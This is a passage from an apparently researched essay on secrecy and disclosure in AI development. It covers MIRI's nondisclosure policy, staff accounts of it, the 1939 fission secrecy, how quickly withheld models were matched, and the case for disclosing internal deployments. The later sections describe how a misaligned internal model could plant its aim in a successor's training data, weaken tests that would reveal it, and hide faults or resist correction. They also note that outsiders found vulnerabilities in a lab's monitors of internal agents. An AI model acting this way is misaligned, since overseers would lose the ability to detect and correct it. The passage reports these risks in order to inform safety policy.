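| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that it is part of | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can hand over tasks to a more capable one | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop a system's parts from working against one another | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI warned that these scores did not reliably show its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would choose to disclose. Outsiders therefore lost one of their few ways to check MIRI's work against its own expectations.

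MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the secret research by the end of 2020. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some looked for a way to rescue the work, and others turned to new projects. Most of MIRI's research was still private.

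Soares couldn't say whether the project failed because his team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. But if the theory was wrong, a critic who read it in 2018 might have saved MIRI two years. The work may still have been worth hiding, since a theory that is useless for alignment can give somebody at a large lab an idea. Outsiders can't judge either possibility or learn from mistakes that MIRI never described.

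Some of the work MIRI did release was influential. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system might end up pursuing a goal of its own, is probably the best example. A MIRI intern wrote it with Garrabrant and three people from outside the institute, the kind of collaboration that Soares expected to become harder. Comparing its influence with that of the secret research isn't quite fair, because outsiders couldn't read that research or build on it.

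MIRI then reversed its position on outreach. In 2018 Soares had insisted that its aim was research, not persuasion. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Since 2023 MIRI had been seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Many readers welcomed this, and one called it humble. Another predicted that MIRI would achieve little in politics and discourage people from technical work.

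The new strategy required much more openness about the danger, but not about methods. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later MIRI researchers proposed a treaty that would restrict research bringing superintelligence closer, including research into better algorithms. Such a treaty addresses a weakness of the 2018 policy, which couldn't stop anyone outside MIRI from speeding up AI.

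### What secrecy did to colleagues

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes the secrecy that was already developing at MIRI before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, writes that many researchers moved to secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She says managers told her and others not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

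Taylor linked the change to a growing belief among MIRI's leaders that AGI would come soon. If she is right, MIRI became more secretive for roughly the reason given in the usual timing argument. However, Soares later wrote that short timelines made one of MIRI's main worries less important.

The caution also extended to matters that had little to do with how to build AI. Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, but people discouraged her, arguing that a serious public conversation about the question would make AGI come sooner. Others told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. The rules also made her reluctant to describe them, so she found it hard to get an outside opinion on whether they were reasonable.

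In October 2017 Taylor, who had been taking psychedelic drugs, had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in hospital. During the episode she believed she had destroyed parts of the world. She asked whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that an ordinary act like writing a blog post could destroy the world. She thought she had done some of her best research at MIRI, and she didn't regret choosing it over Google.

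Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out important context. He attributed her troubles mainly to a circle of MIRI's critics she belonged to, which he said encouraged drug use and distrust of the institute. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), a second essay written partly to answer him, Taylor reported that his reply reached a score of 382 in readers' votes, while her first post fell from more than 200 to 61. Soares, who had worked with her, thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood several conversations, including some with him. He kept his reply short because he didn't want people to think that a former employer would challenge anyone who complained.

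The rule against asking colleagues about their work is easier to assess than the cause of an illness, and LessWrong readers argued about it at length. One thought it made no sense to keep secrets from people who had joined MIRI because they understood the danger, and who would think best if they could talk to one another. Another answered that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies all limit information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip. A critic of the rule replied that it was stricter than this required, because researchers could have told each other that they had a secret project without saying what it was, which would have revealed almost nothing about AI.

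Commenters also discussed what happens to someone who is struggling with a secret. One reader assumed that military organisations employ therapists with whom staff can discuss classified work. But a commenter who had done classified work for an American company said that employees had to report mental health problems to the security office and could lose their clearance for doing so, which gave them good reason to say nothing. MIRI was not unusual in failing to solve this problem, but its employees carried an extra burden if they believed that a careless remark could help to end the world.

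Several people with experience of MIRI and nearby organisations thought Taylor had exaggerated when she compared MIRI with Leverage Research, a group in the same social circles whose former members had described serious psychological harm. One said Leverage had been far more secretive than anywhere else they knew in the community, but acknowledged that MIRI might have controlled information more tightly than they had realised.

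### A year of research behind closed doors

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives a later and less personal example of the drawbacks of secrecy. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team that Soares mentored for about one week in six. The team was trying to understand how an AI's abilities might outgrow the training meant to keep it safe. Soares wouldn't share most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were too close to insights that would help advance AI capabilities. He judged that if the team were good enough to succeed, it could manage without them.

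As Kwa understood the rule, team members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group but could share their own as they saw fit. But the purpose of the project was to learn to think as Soares did, so nobody could separate his ideas from theirs. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about which insights had come from which, and they ended up sharing very little.

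The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Kwa later roughly estimated a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities and, if so, a 15% to 50% chance that it would spread, depending on how widely the team talked. The combined risk is about 2% to 8%. He had previously put the first figure at 45%, which would triple the risk. He stressed that the numbers were very rough and that people can't easily distinguish a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. A group that can't tell them apart and always assumes the higher figure will keep nearly everything secret.

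Kwa would have left earlier if secrecy had not delayed criticism of the team's plans. That criticism came when the team finally spoke to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at MIRI. Kwa concluded that they should have worked in public until they produced something impressive and only then gone private, because he thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely. Nesov had recommended the same order in 2012 for Friendly AI research as a whole.

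Kwa's colleagues didn't all agree. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, thought the security rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results and thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. But he valued learning a view of the problem that he thought no one could get from MIRI's publications alone.

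Soares, by contrast, said that his agreement left decisions about privacy to Vivek Hebbar, who had started the team, and that he had tried to tell the others this. Kwa acknowledged that Soares had insisted on secrecy in only a couple of cases and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. So the team may have been more secretive than anyone required. That is an easy mistake to make under a vague rule, because the advice people lose by sharing too little seems minor compared with the risk of feeling responsible for a catastrophe.

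### Who should decide what to publish

MIRI's policy let the people who had done the research decide whether to disclose it. Others in the same circles proposed different arrangements, and the disagreements were mostly about who should judge and how much evidence of danger they should need before withholding research.

In a document that he wrote in 2017 and MIRI published in 2022, Yudkowsky named six qualities that an AGI project would need in order to be adequate, including "research closure", the ability to keep its ideas from spreading. He listed trustworthy leadership and protection against spies and thieves as separate requirements. On this view, a project that has never learned to keep a secret isn't fit to build AGI, even if the papers it has published were harmless. The project's leaders would decide what to withhold, and its staff would have to accept that.

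This is a better argument for early secrecy than the danger of any particular result. As one LessWrong commenter observed, by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up rules for protecting it. Another commenter granted that a plan to build AGI before everyone else was hard to imagine without secrecy, but doubted that MIRI could outpace DeepMind, especially if its researchers didn't talk to one another. Yudkowsky's requirement also doesn't answer Hibbard's old question of how outsiders would know that the people in charge deserved their trust, and secrecy makes that harder to find out.

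Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, tried to turn these concerns into company policy. Several of its founders came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective known for releasing language models openly. EleutherAI had found it hard to handle dangerous information in a community that anyone could join. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) drew on comments from Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and many others. It classified information as secret (for named individuals), private (for a particular group) or public. Each project's leader and a company-wide coordinator decided which level applied.

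Conjecture published the policy partly so that people could hold the company to it. It also hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk more freely if each knew how the other handled confidential information. This might have helped with the isolation that Soares had accepted as a drawback. A reader complained that the policy explained how to handle dangerous information but hardly explained how to recognise it. It listed five kinds of information to presume dangerous and left the rest to the judgement of the project leaders and the coordinator. A fuller public list would have been easier to apply and criticise, but it might have drawn attention to the most dangerous topics, as one of Muehlhauser's readers had warned in 2012.

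The 2023 dispute over interpretability concerned research that almost everyone in the field wanted done. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the internal parts of a trained model produce its answers. This could reveal whether a model is deceiving its users, but people who understand why a model works may also see how to build a better one. In April Soares wrote that he still supported the research but wanted researchers to stop publishing if they came to understand AI well enough to advance its capabilities significantly. He didn't think they had got that far.

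Later that month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed the arguments and concluded that most interpretability work should be published, because publication lets others check results and brings newcomers into a small field. If a finding seemed especially likely to help capabilities, they wanted researchers to consider it individually and consult other people first. Researchers would still decide for themselves, but their default would be to publish, the reverse of MIRI's rule.

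Some evidence already suggested that the worry was reasonable. In 2022 Anthropic researchers had published a study of "induction heads", parts of a language model that make it more likely to repeat a pair of words that appeared earlier in a text. Later that year, a Stanford-led group used small tests based on this behaviour while designing H3, a proposed alternative to much of the Transformer. So published interpretability work did help people design new kinds of model. But the Stanford group might have found other tests, and nobody has shown that the study brought AGI noticeably closer. The example is stronger evidence for Soares's claim that basic insights can spread in unexpected directions than for keeping them all secret.

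Some people wanted much more secrecy than Soares did. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nearly every idea about AI was potentially dangerous and should stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers, leaving LessWrong to teach general reasoning skills. It argued that alignment was much harder than building AI, and that far fewer people were working on it. But this would require every researcher to know whom to trust, and newcomers who didn't already know the right people would be unable to join the conversations.

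In practice, the field has mostly kept publishing interpretability research. In May 2025, Anthropic, which rarely publishes capabilities research, released free tools that let outsiders trace how an open-weight model reaches an answer.

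## How much time withholding buys

MIRI, Conjecture and OpenAI assumed that rivals would take longer to find an idea if its discoverers kept quiet about it. Whether secrecy is worth its drawbacks depends on how long the delay is. Safety writers looking for evidence have often started with nuclear fission, because in 1939 a few physicists tried to keep fission results from Germany before any government asked them to.

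### Szilard and the fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England, had worried about this since 1933. He realised that if a neutron hitting an atom made it release two more particles, the process might sustain itself and release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' papers, quotes his prediction that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

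Szilard's colleagues had fair reasons to ignore him. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace recorded the historian's view that the patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had observed. Szilard planned to begin his search with iridium, about 15 elements away from uranium.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each split released. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they agreed to stop. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

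Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to hold them. Szilard's friends devised a scheme for journals to receive papers as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Prominent British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

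Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he expected somebody to break the pact and publish first, which might cost him the funding he needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the proposal. He also thought the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway, and he believed, because of a mistaken news report, that a laboratory in Washington had already beaten him to his result.

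Nearly everyone had accepted the voluntary pact, but it failed because his small laboratory published its results. On 22 April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

### What wartime secrecy prevented

Secrecy worked better in 1940, as the German army overran France. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold another. Turner didn't realise that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the first step of that route, because the physicists who wrote it hadn't seen the connection with fission either. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.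 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a committee to review papers before publication, and within a few weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

The best-known success of this period was keeping a measurement of graphite, a form of carbon, secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few, and a colleague persuaded him not to publish the figure. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

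*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this story. It argues that equally poor test results in January 1941 discouraged both Fermi and his German counterpart, Walther Bothe, according to the summary in EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*. The Americans succeeded with graphite because they found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania later that year. Fermi's earlier figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would have needed to find a source of it.

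MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Grace, similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent American names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen America's wartime research, warned President Truman that the Soviet Union would probably still benefit considerably from American science through espionage. He thought the real secret of the bomb lay mostly in construction details and manufacturing processes. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

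Wellerstein values the 1939 campaign mainly because it got physicists thinking about security and created a review system that gradually grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a project should learn to keep secrets before it has dangerous ones. It is only one case, though, and Ord (2022) recommends treating the bomb's history as a similar case to learn from rather than an exact guide.

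### Copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, and about six months passed before anyone published a copy. Two graduate students at Brown University released a model of the same size that August, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own version in June, but people in the field persuaded him not to release it. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, so the delay came from withholding the weights, training code and data.

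GPT-3 took longer to copy. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when each was produced, how much computing it used, what that computing cost and how many people worked on it. He distinguished four ways a model can spread: somebody publishes it, somebody copies it exactly, somebody makes a small change to a known method, or two groups have the same idea independently. He left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have mattered so far.

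DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and by then replicating it had become much cheaper.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
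| All computing, including failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Secrecy explains little of the 23 months, since OpenAI had published most of what Meta needed to know. The main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for part of the fall in cost. Published tools and methods also made the work easier. Cottier called this process a "diffusion cascade", in which smaller models, data and software spread first and help people build the large model that a lab has kept private.

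DeepMind and Google already had the computers and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. OpenAI showed them this by publishing. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it secret, it would have taken about six more months for anyone else to discover either. His 90% range was one to 18 months.

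Labs have also delayed papers instead of suppressing them. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing models

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that set out in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In a 2021 post he argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed a large model whose inner workings they could study. He also thought withholding one would hardly hinder a well-funded group, because OpenAI had already shown the approach worked.

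Cottier's study supports him about well-funded groups, but it suggests that smaller ones faced a barrier. Up to late 2022, Cottier found no GPT-3-like model that academics, volunteers or very small companies had built on their own. EleutherAI ran into the same barrier, and its largest model that year had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Its work still helped others. Meta, for example, used part of the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of text, to train OPT-175B.

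Publishing a model's weights for researchers makes it hard to keep the model from everyone else. Leahy's argument was strongest for models that could do little harm. He later co-founded Conjecture, which adopted much stricter rules.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, is a better test of secrecy about methods. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024. The company published little about how it had trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights and a paper explaining the method.

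Whether DeepSeek had caught up depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that R1 matched o1-preview on its index, which put R1 130 days behind the closed frontier when it was released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different benchmarks and found that R1 was still 12 points short of o1-preview. DeepSeek closed that gap with a revised version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used an unusual set of machine-learning tasks and found that no open model had matched o1 on them after 11 months.

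DeepSeek needed four months at most to learn how to build a reasoning model, and at least twice as long to build one as good on some measures. The shorter figure is a better guide to how long a method can be kept secret, because the longer ones also reflect differences in computing power, data and experience.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

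### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Several groups now track how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it finds the most recent date when the leading closed model wasn't clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It then averages the gaps between the two dates. The average was four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

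The "clearly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch recalculates its index many times with random selections of the benchmark scores, and treats an open model as level if it wins in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model needed the higher score outright, the gap would be six months.

Raschka counts back from the day a developer releases an open model's weights to the day a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. This is why release-day figures show a smaller gap than averages do. If a lab released an open model every four months, each two months behind on its first day, the gap would grow from two months to six before each new release and average four.

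Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
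| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks, time to match Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo on its release | 175 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
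| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that developers of open models tune them more heavily for well-known tests, so the usual estimates of the gap are probably too low. Release dates also distort the gap. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If a closed lab holds a model for five months before release, and an open lab holds a comparable one for one month and releases it four months after the closed lab's, the open lab finished its model eight months later. If a lab never releases its best models, release dates understate its lead even more.

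In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 pointed out that the direction of the comparison also matters. All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. That could be much longer than the table's figures if the leader has just made an unusually large advance.

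Cloutier and colleagues reported that, across three eras, open models caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before. Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and the latest figure depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Open models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests.

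None of these gaps measures the effect of secrecy alone. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it would probably have stayed ahead of them if it had published everything. The comparison also leaves out a leading lab's closest rivals, the other leading labs. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 5 February 2026, and Google followed two weeks later. The three scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. All three companies had been keeping their methods from one another, and on public evidence none had gained a large enough lead to pause for long without losing it.

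### How secrets get out

A lab that stops publishing papers closes one route by which its ideas reach rivals. Several others stay open.

| How a secret escapes | What would slow it | Does a refusal to publish stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, code and weights | Keeping them private | Yes |
| Departing staff and gossip | Better pay, contracts, telling fewer people | No |
| Theft | Stronger security | No, and thieves have more to gain |
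| A model's own answers | Limiting who can use the model | No |
| Independent discovery | Nothing within the lab's control | No |
| News that something works | Hiding the result | Only if it covers results as well as methods |

Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral. This doesn't always help the lab that is behind, because rich labs also hire from poorer ones. A lab can limit the loss by telling each employee less, as MIRI did, but then its researchers can't help one another as easily.

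Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, may be the most useful way for labs with little computing power to catch up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. Epoch AI noted that around 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

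This works better when the student model is larger. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch guessed that the technique could make up for a severalfold shortage of computing power but probably not a tenfold one. A lab can prevent it by keeping its best model to itself or selling access to only a few customers, but it would lose most of its sales.

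Szilard's group failed to keep the discovery secret because researchers in Paris and New York independently detected the neutrons within weeks of each other. Independent discovery is most likely when many people have the same tools and work on the same problems, as AI researchers now do.

News of a success can help other labs more than the details do. Of the factors Cottier identified, publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up the development of similar models. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put far more effort into it. OpenAI hid how it had trained o1 but had to show customers what the model could do, so every other lab learned that the approach was worth pursuing.

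### Six months of safety work

In Bostrom's example, the leader needs six months to make a finished system safe. Evidence from AI suggests that a method can be kept from a capable follower for roughly four to seven months. The method behind o1 lasted four months at most, academics took seven months to get near AlphaFold 2, and Cottier guessed six months for GPT-3. Secrecy might therefore give the leader just enough time, or a couple of months too little.

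Even this range probably overstates how long secrecy delays a follower, because the follower also needs time to train its model. Epoch's illustrative figure for this is three months. If DeepSeek needed that long for R1, it would have been about 90 days behind even if OpenAI had published everything on the first day, so OpenAI's silence about its methods accounts for only about 40 of the 130 days. A rival with as much computing power as the leader might already be working on the same idea, in which case secrecy would hardly delay it.

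A lab gains more time if nobody knows it has succeeded. Keeping a finished system private prevents competitors from finding out that it works and from learning from its answers. OpenAI withheld GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, longer than Bostrom's six months, and no competitor released an equal in that time. But GPT-4 had few close rivals. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that Anthropic waited only about 114 days between training Claude Mythos and releasing Fable, a later product, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026.

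The delays gained by withholding discoveries don't add up over the years. A lab that makes a discovery every few months and hides each for five months stays about five months ahead, and a six-month pause would use up the whole lead. AI may speed up the leader's own research. Five months could then contain much more progress than it does now, including progress on safety, but the leader would also have a more capable system to make safe.

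The longer delays came mainly from a lack of resources rather than ideas. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3, even though most of the method had been published, because computing was expensive and experienced people were scarce. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to build its own bomb, even with the help of spies, because it had to build the industry that produces the material for one. Cottier therefore recommended that anyone trying to slow the spread of dangerous AI focus on access to computing power and put only some effort into guarding algorithms.

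## Secret systems and the demand for disclosure

Since 2025, many of the people who worry most about AGI have asked labs not to hide finished systems. This is surprising, because a finished system looks like the most useful secret for those who want the front-runner to have time for safety work. A lab can often keep a system to itself for longer than a method, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The people asking for disclosure want outsiders to know what the strongest systems can do, what labs use them for, and why the labs think this is safe. Few of them want labs to publish their training methods or the weights of their best models.

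### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He used to think openness about AGI development was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, which had also been the Singularity Institute's plan. In 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

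He guessed that the public typically heard of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the builders of AGI to wait longer to disclose it while they used it to automate their research. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

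Kokotajlo thought this would most likely end with a superhuman AI that the group wrongly believed to be aligned. Researchers can find and fix most faults in a system, but some faults would lead the AI to hide them or resist correction. Once an AI is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, one such fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the AI did work as intended, the group could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid trial for its earlier reckless decisions. He no longer trusted good people to resist such temptations.

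Kokotajlo had also come to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not a lab announced its progress. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but the Soviet Union found out about it. He expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret AGI project in the same way, so secrecy would mainly keep Americans uninformed.

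This is a good answer for a government with excellent spies. It is weaker for other American companies and developers of open-weight models, who probably learn much less by spying. An announcement of a secret AGI could show them what was worth pursuing, as the release of o1 did, and in some of the race models such news makes close rivals less careful. Kokotajlo's case is therefore strongest if the race is already so intense that news can't make it much worse. He said he wasn't confident in the argument and was even less confident in any particular set of policies.

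His proposals go well beyond anything labs do now. Companies would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached an agreed score, they would publish their best internal results on every capability they tracked. They would also publish a safety case, which explains why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without clearing their comments first. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. He estimated that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

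The researchers' access would be the hardest part to reconcile with keeping methods secret. Epoch AI thought 4 billion tokens would be enough to distil a model like R1. Ten thousand researchers would collect that many if each saved 400,000, the length of a few novels. A lab can spot one account downloading billions of tokens, but it couldn't easily stop a rival from getting hold of many researchers' ordinary records.

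### What can go wrong inside a lab

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release doesn't suit AI, because a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the lab. Car makers crash-test new models before selling them because the main danger is to customers. METR's argument matters for secrecy because a lab that tests only before release may run its most capable system for months without a full safety check.

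*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. It identifies two main dangers. A misaligned AI could get out of control through its work on AI research, and a company could accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing.

The loss of control could happen gradually. A lab might use a model to help write the training code and data for its successor. If the model has acquired an aim its makers didn't intend, it could add examples to the data that give the successor the same aim, or weaken a test that would have revealed the aim. The successor then works on the next model, with more ability and probably less supervision, because people can't read code as fast as AIs write it. The fault may pass through several generations of models before the lab sells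 anything.

Models also tend to have fewer restrictions inside a lab than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Nobody outside the company sees an internal model, so customers, journalists and academics can't notice when it misbehaves, as they do with a public one.

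Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems the staff have missed. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) mention in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had invited him, so it was presumably among the labs more willing to look for such faults.

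The risk of theft is a serious objection to revealing much about these systems. Thieves could learn from a lab's announcements that it has an extraordinary model to look for, and from its descriptions of safeguards what they would have to get past. Apollo's answer was "targeted transparency", which means informing selected people rather than everyone. This reduces the danger, though an agency that keeps the details on its own computers becomes another target. The objection is much stronger for descriptions of safeguards than for test scores, since a foreign intelligence service able to steal a frontier model probably already knows which companies have one.

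### Whether anyone could hide an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in nearly every field. A company might want to keep one secret to stop competitors from redoubling their efforts, or to avoid regulation, public panic or nationalisation.

Keeping a powerful AI system secret would be hard. Hundreds of employees might know about it, satellites can photograph the data centres, and companies that need billions of dollars usually have to show investors what they are building. Those who think secrecy is possible point out that AI workers would gradually replace the people who might talk, and that a company can monitor everything an AI writes and erase its memory afterwards. The company can earn money by selling weaker models, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it serves customers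 or runs experiments. If an employee raised the alarm, people might dismiss them as yet another person exaggerating what AI can do.

Complete secrecy seems unlikely while people still do much of the work. More than two dozen sources talked to Mills for her November 2026 report on unreleased models. But they gave the public only a general warning, without the test results or documents outsiders would need to judge how serious the situation was.

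A government that learns about such a system may also seize it, as Hibbard predicted in 2005. A lab's leaders could argue in good faith that telling officials would only move dangerous power from a company to a state. Kokotajlo thought they would tell the White House anyway, because a President who knew nothing might shut the project down after hearing from a whistleblower, while one already involved would consider the whistleblower a traitor.

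If he is right, hiding the system from the public doesn't prevent a seizure and may make one easier, since nobody else would know to object. If instead a lab could keep the President uninformed, disclosure does carry that risk. Telling Congress and independent scientists as well as the President would reduce the risk, because no single office could then quietly take control.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

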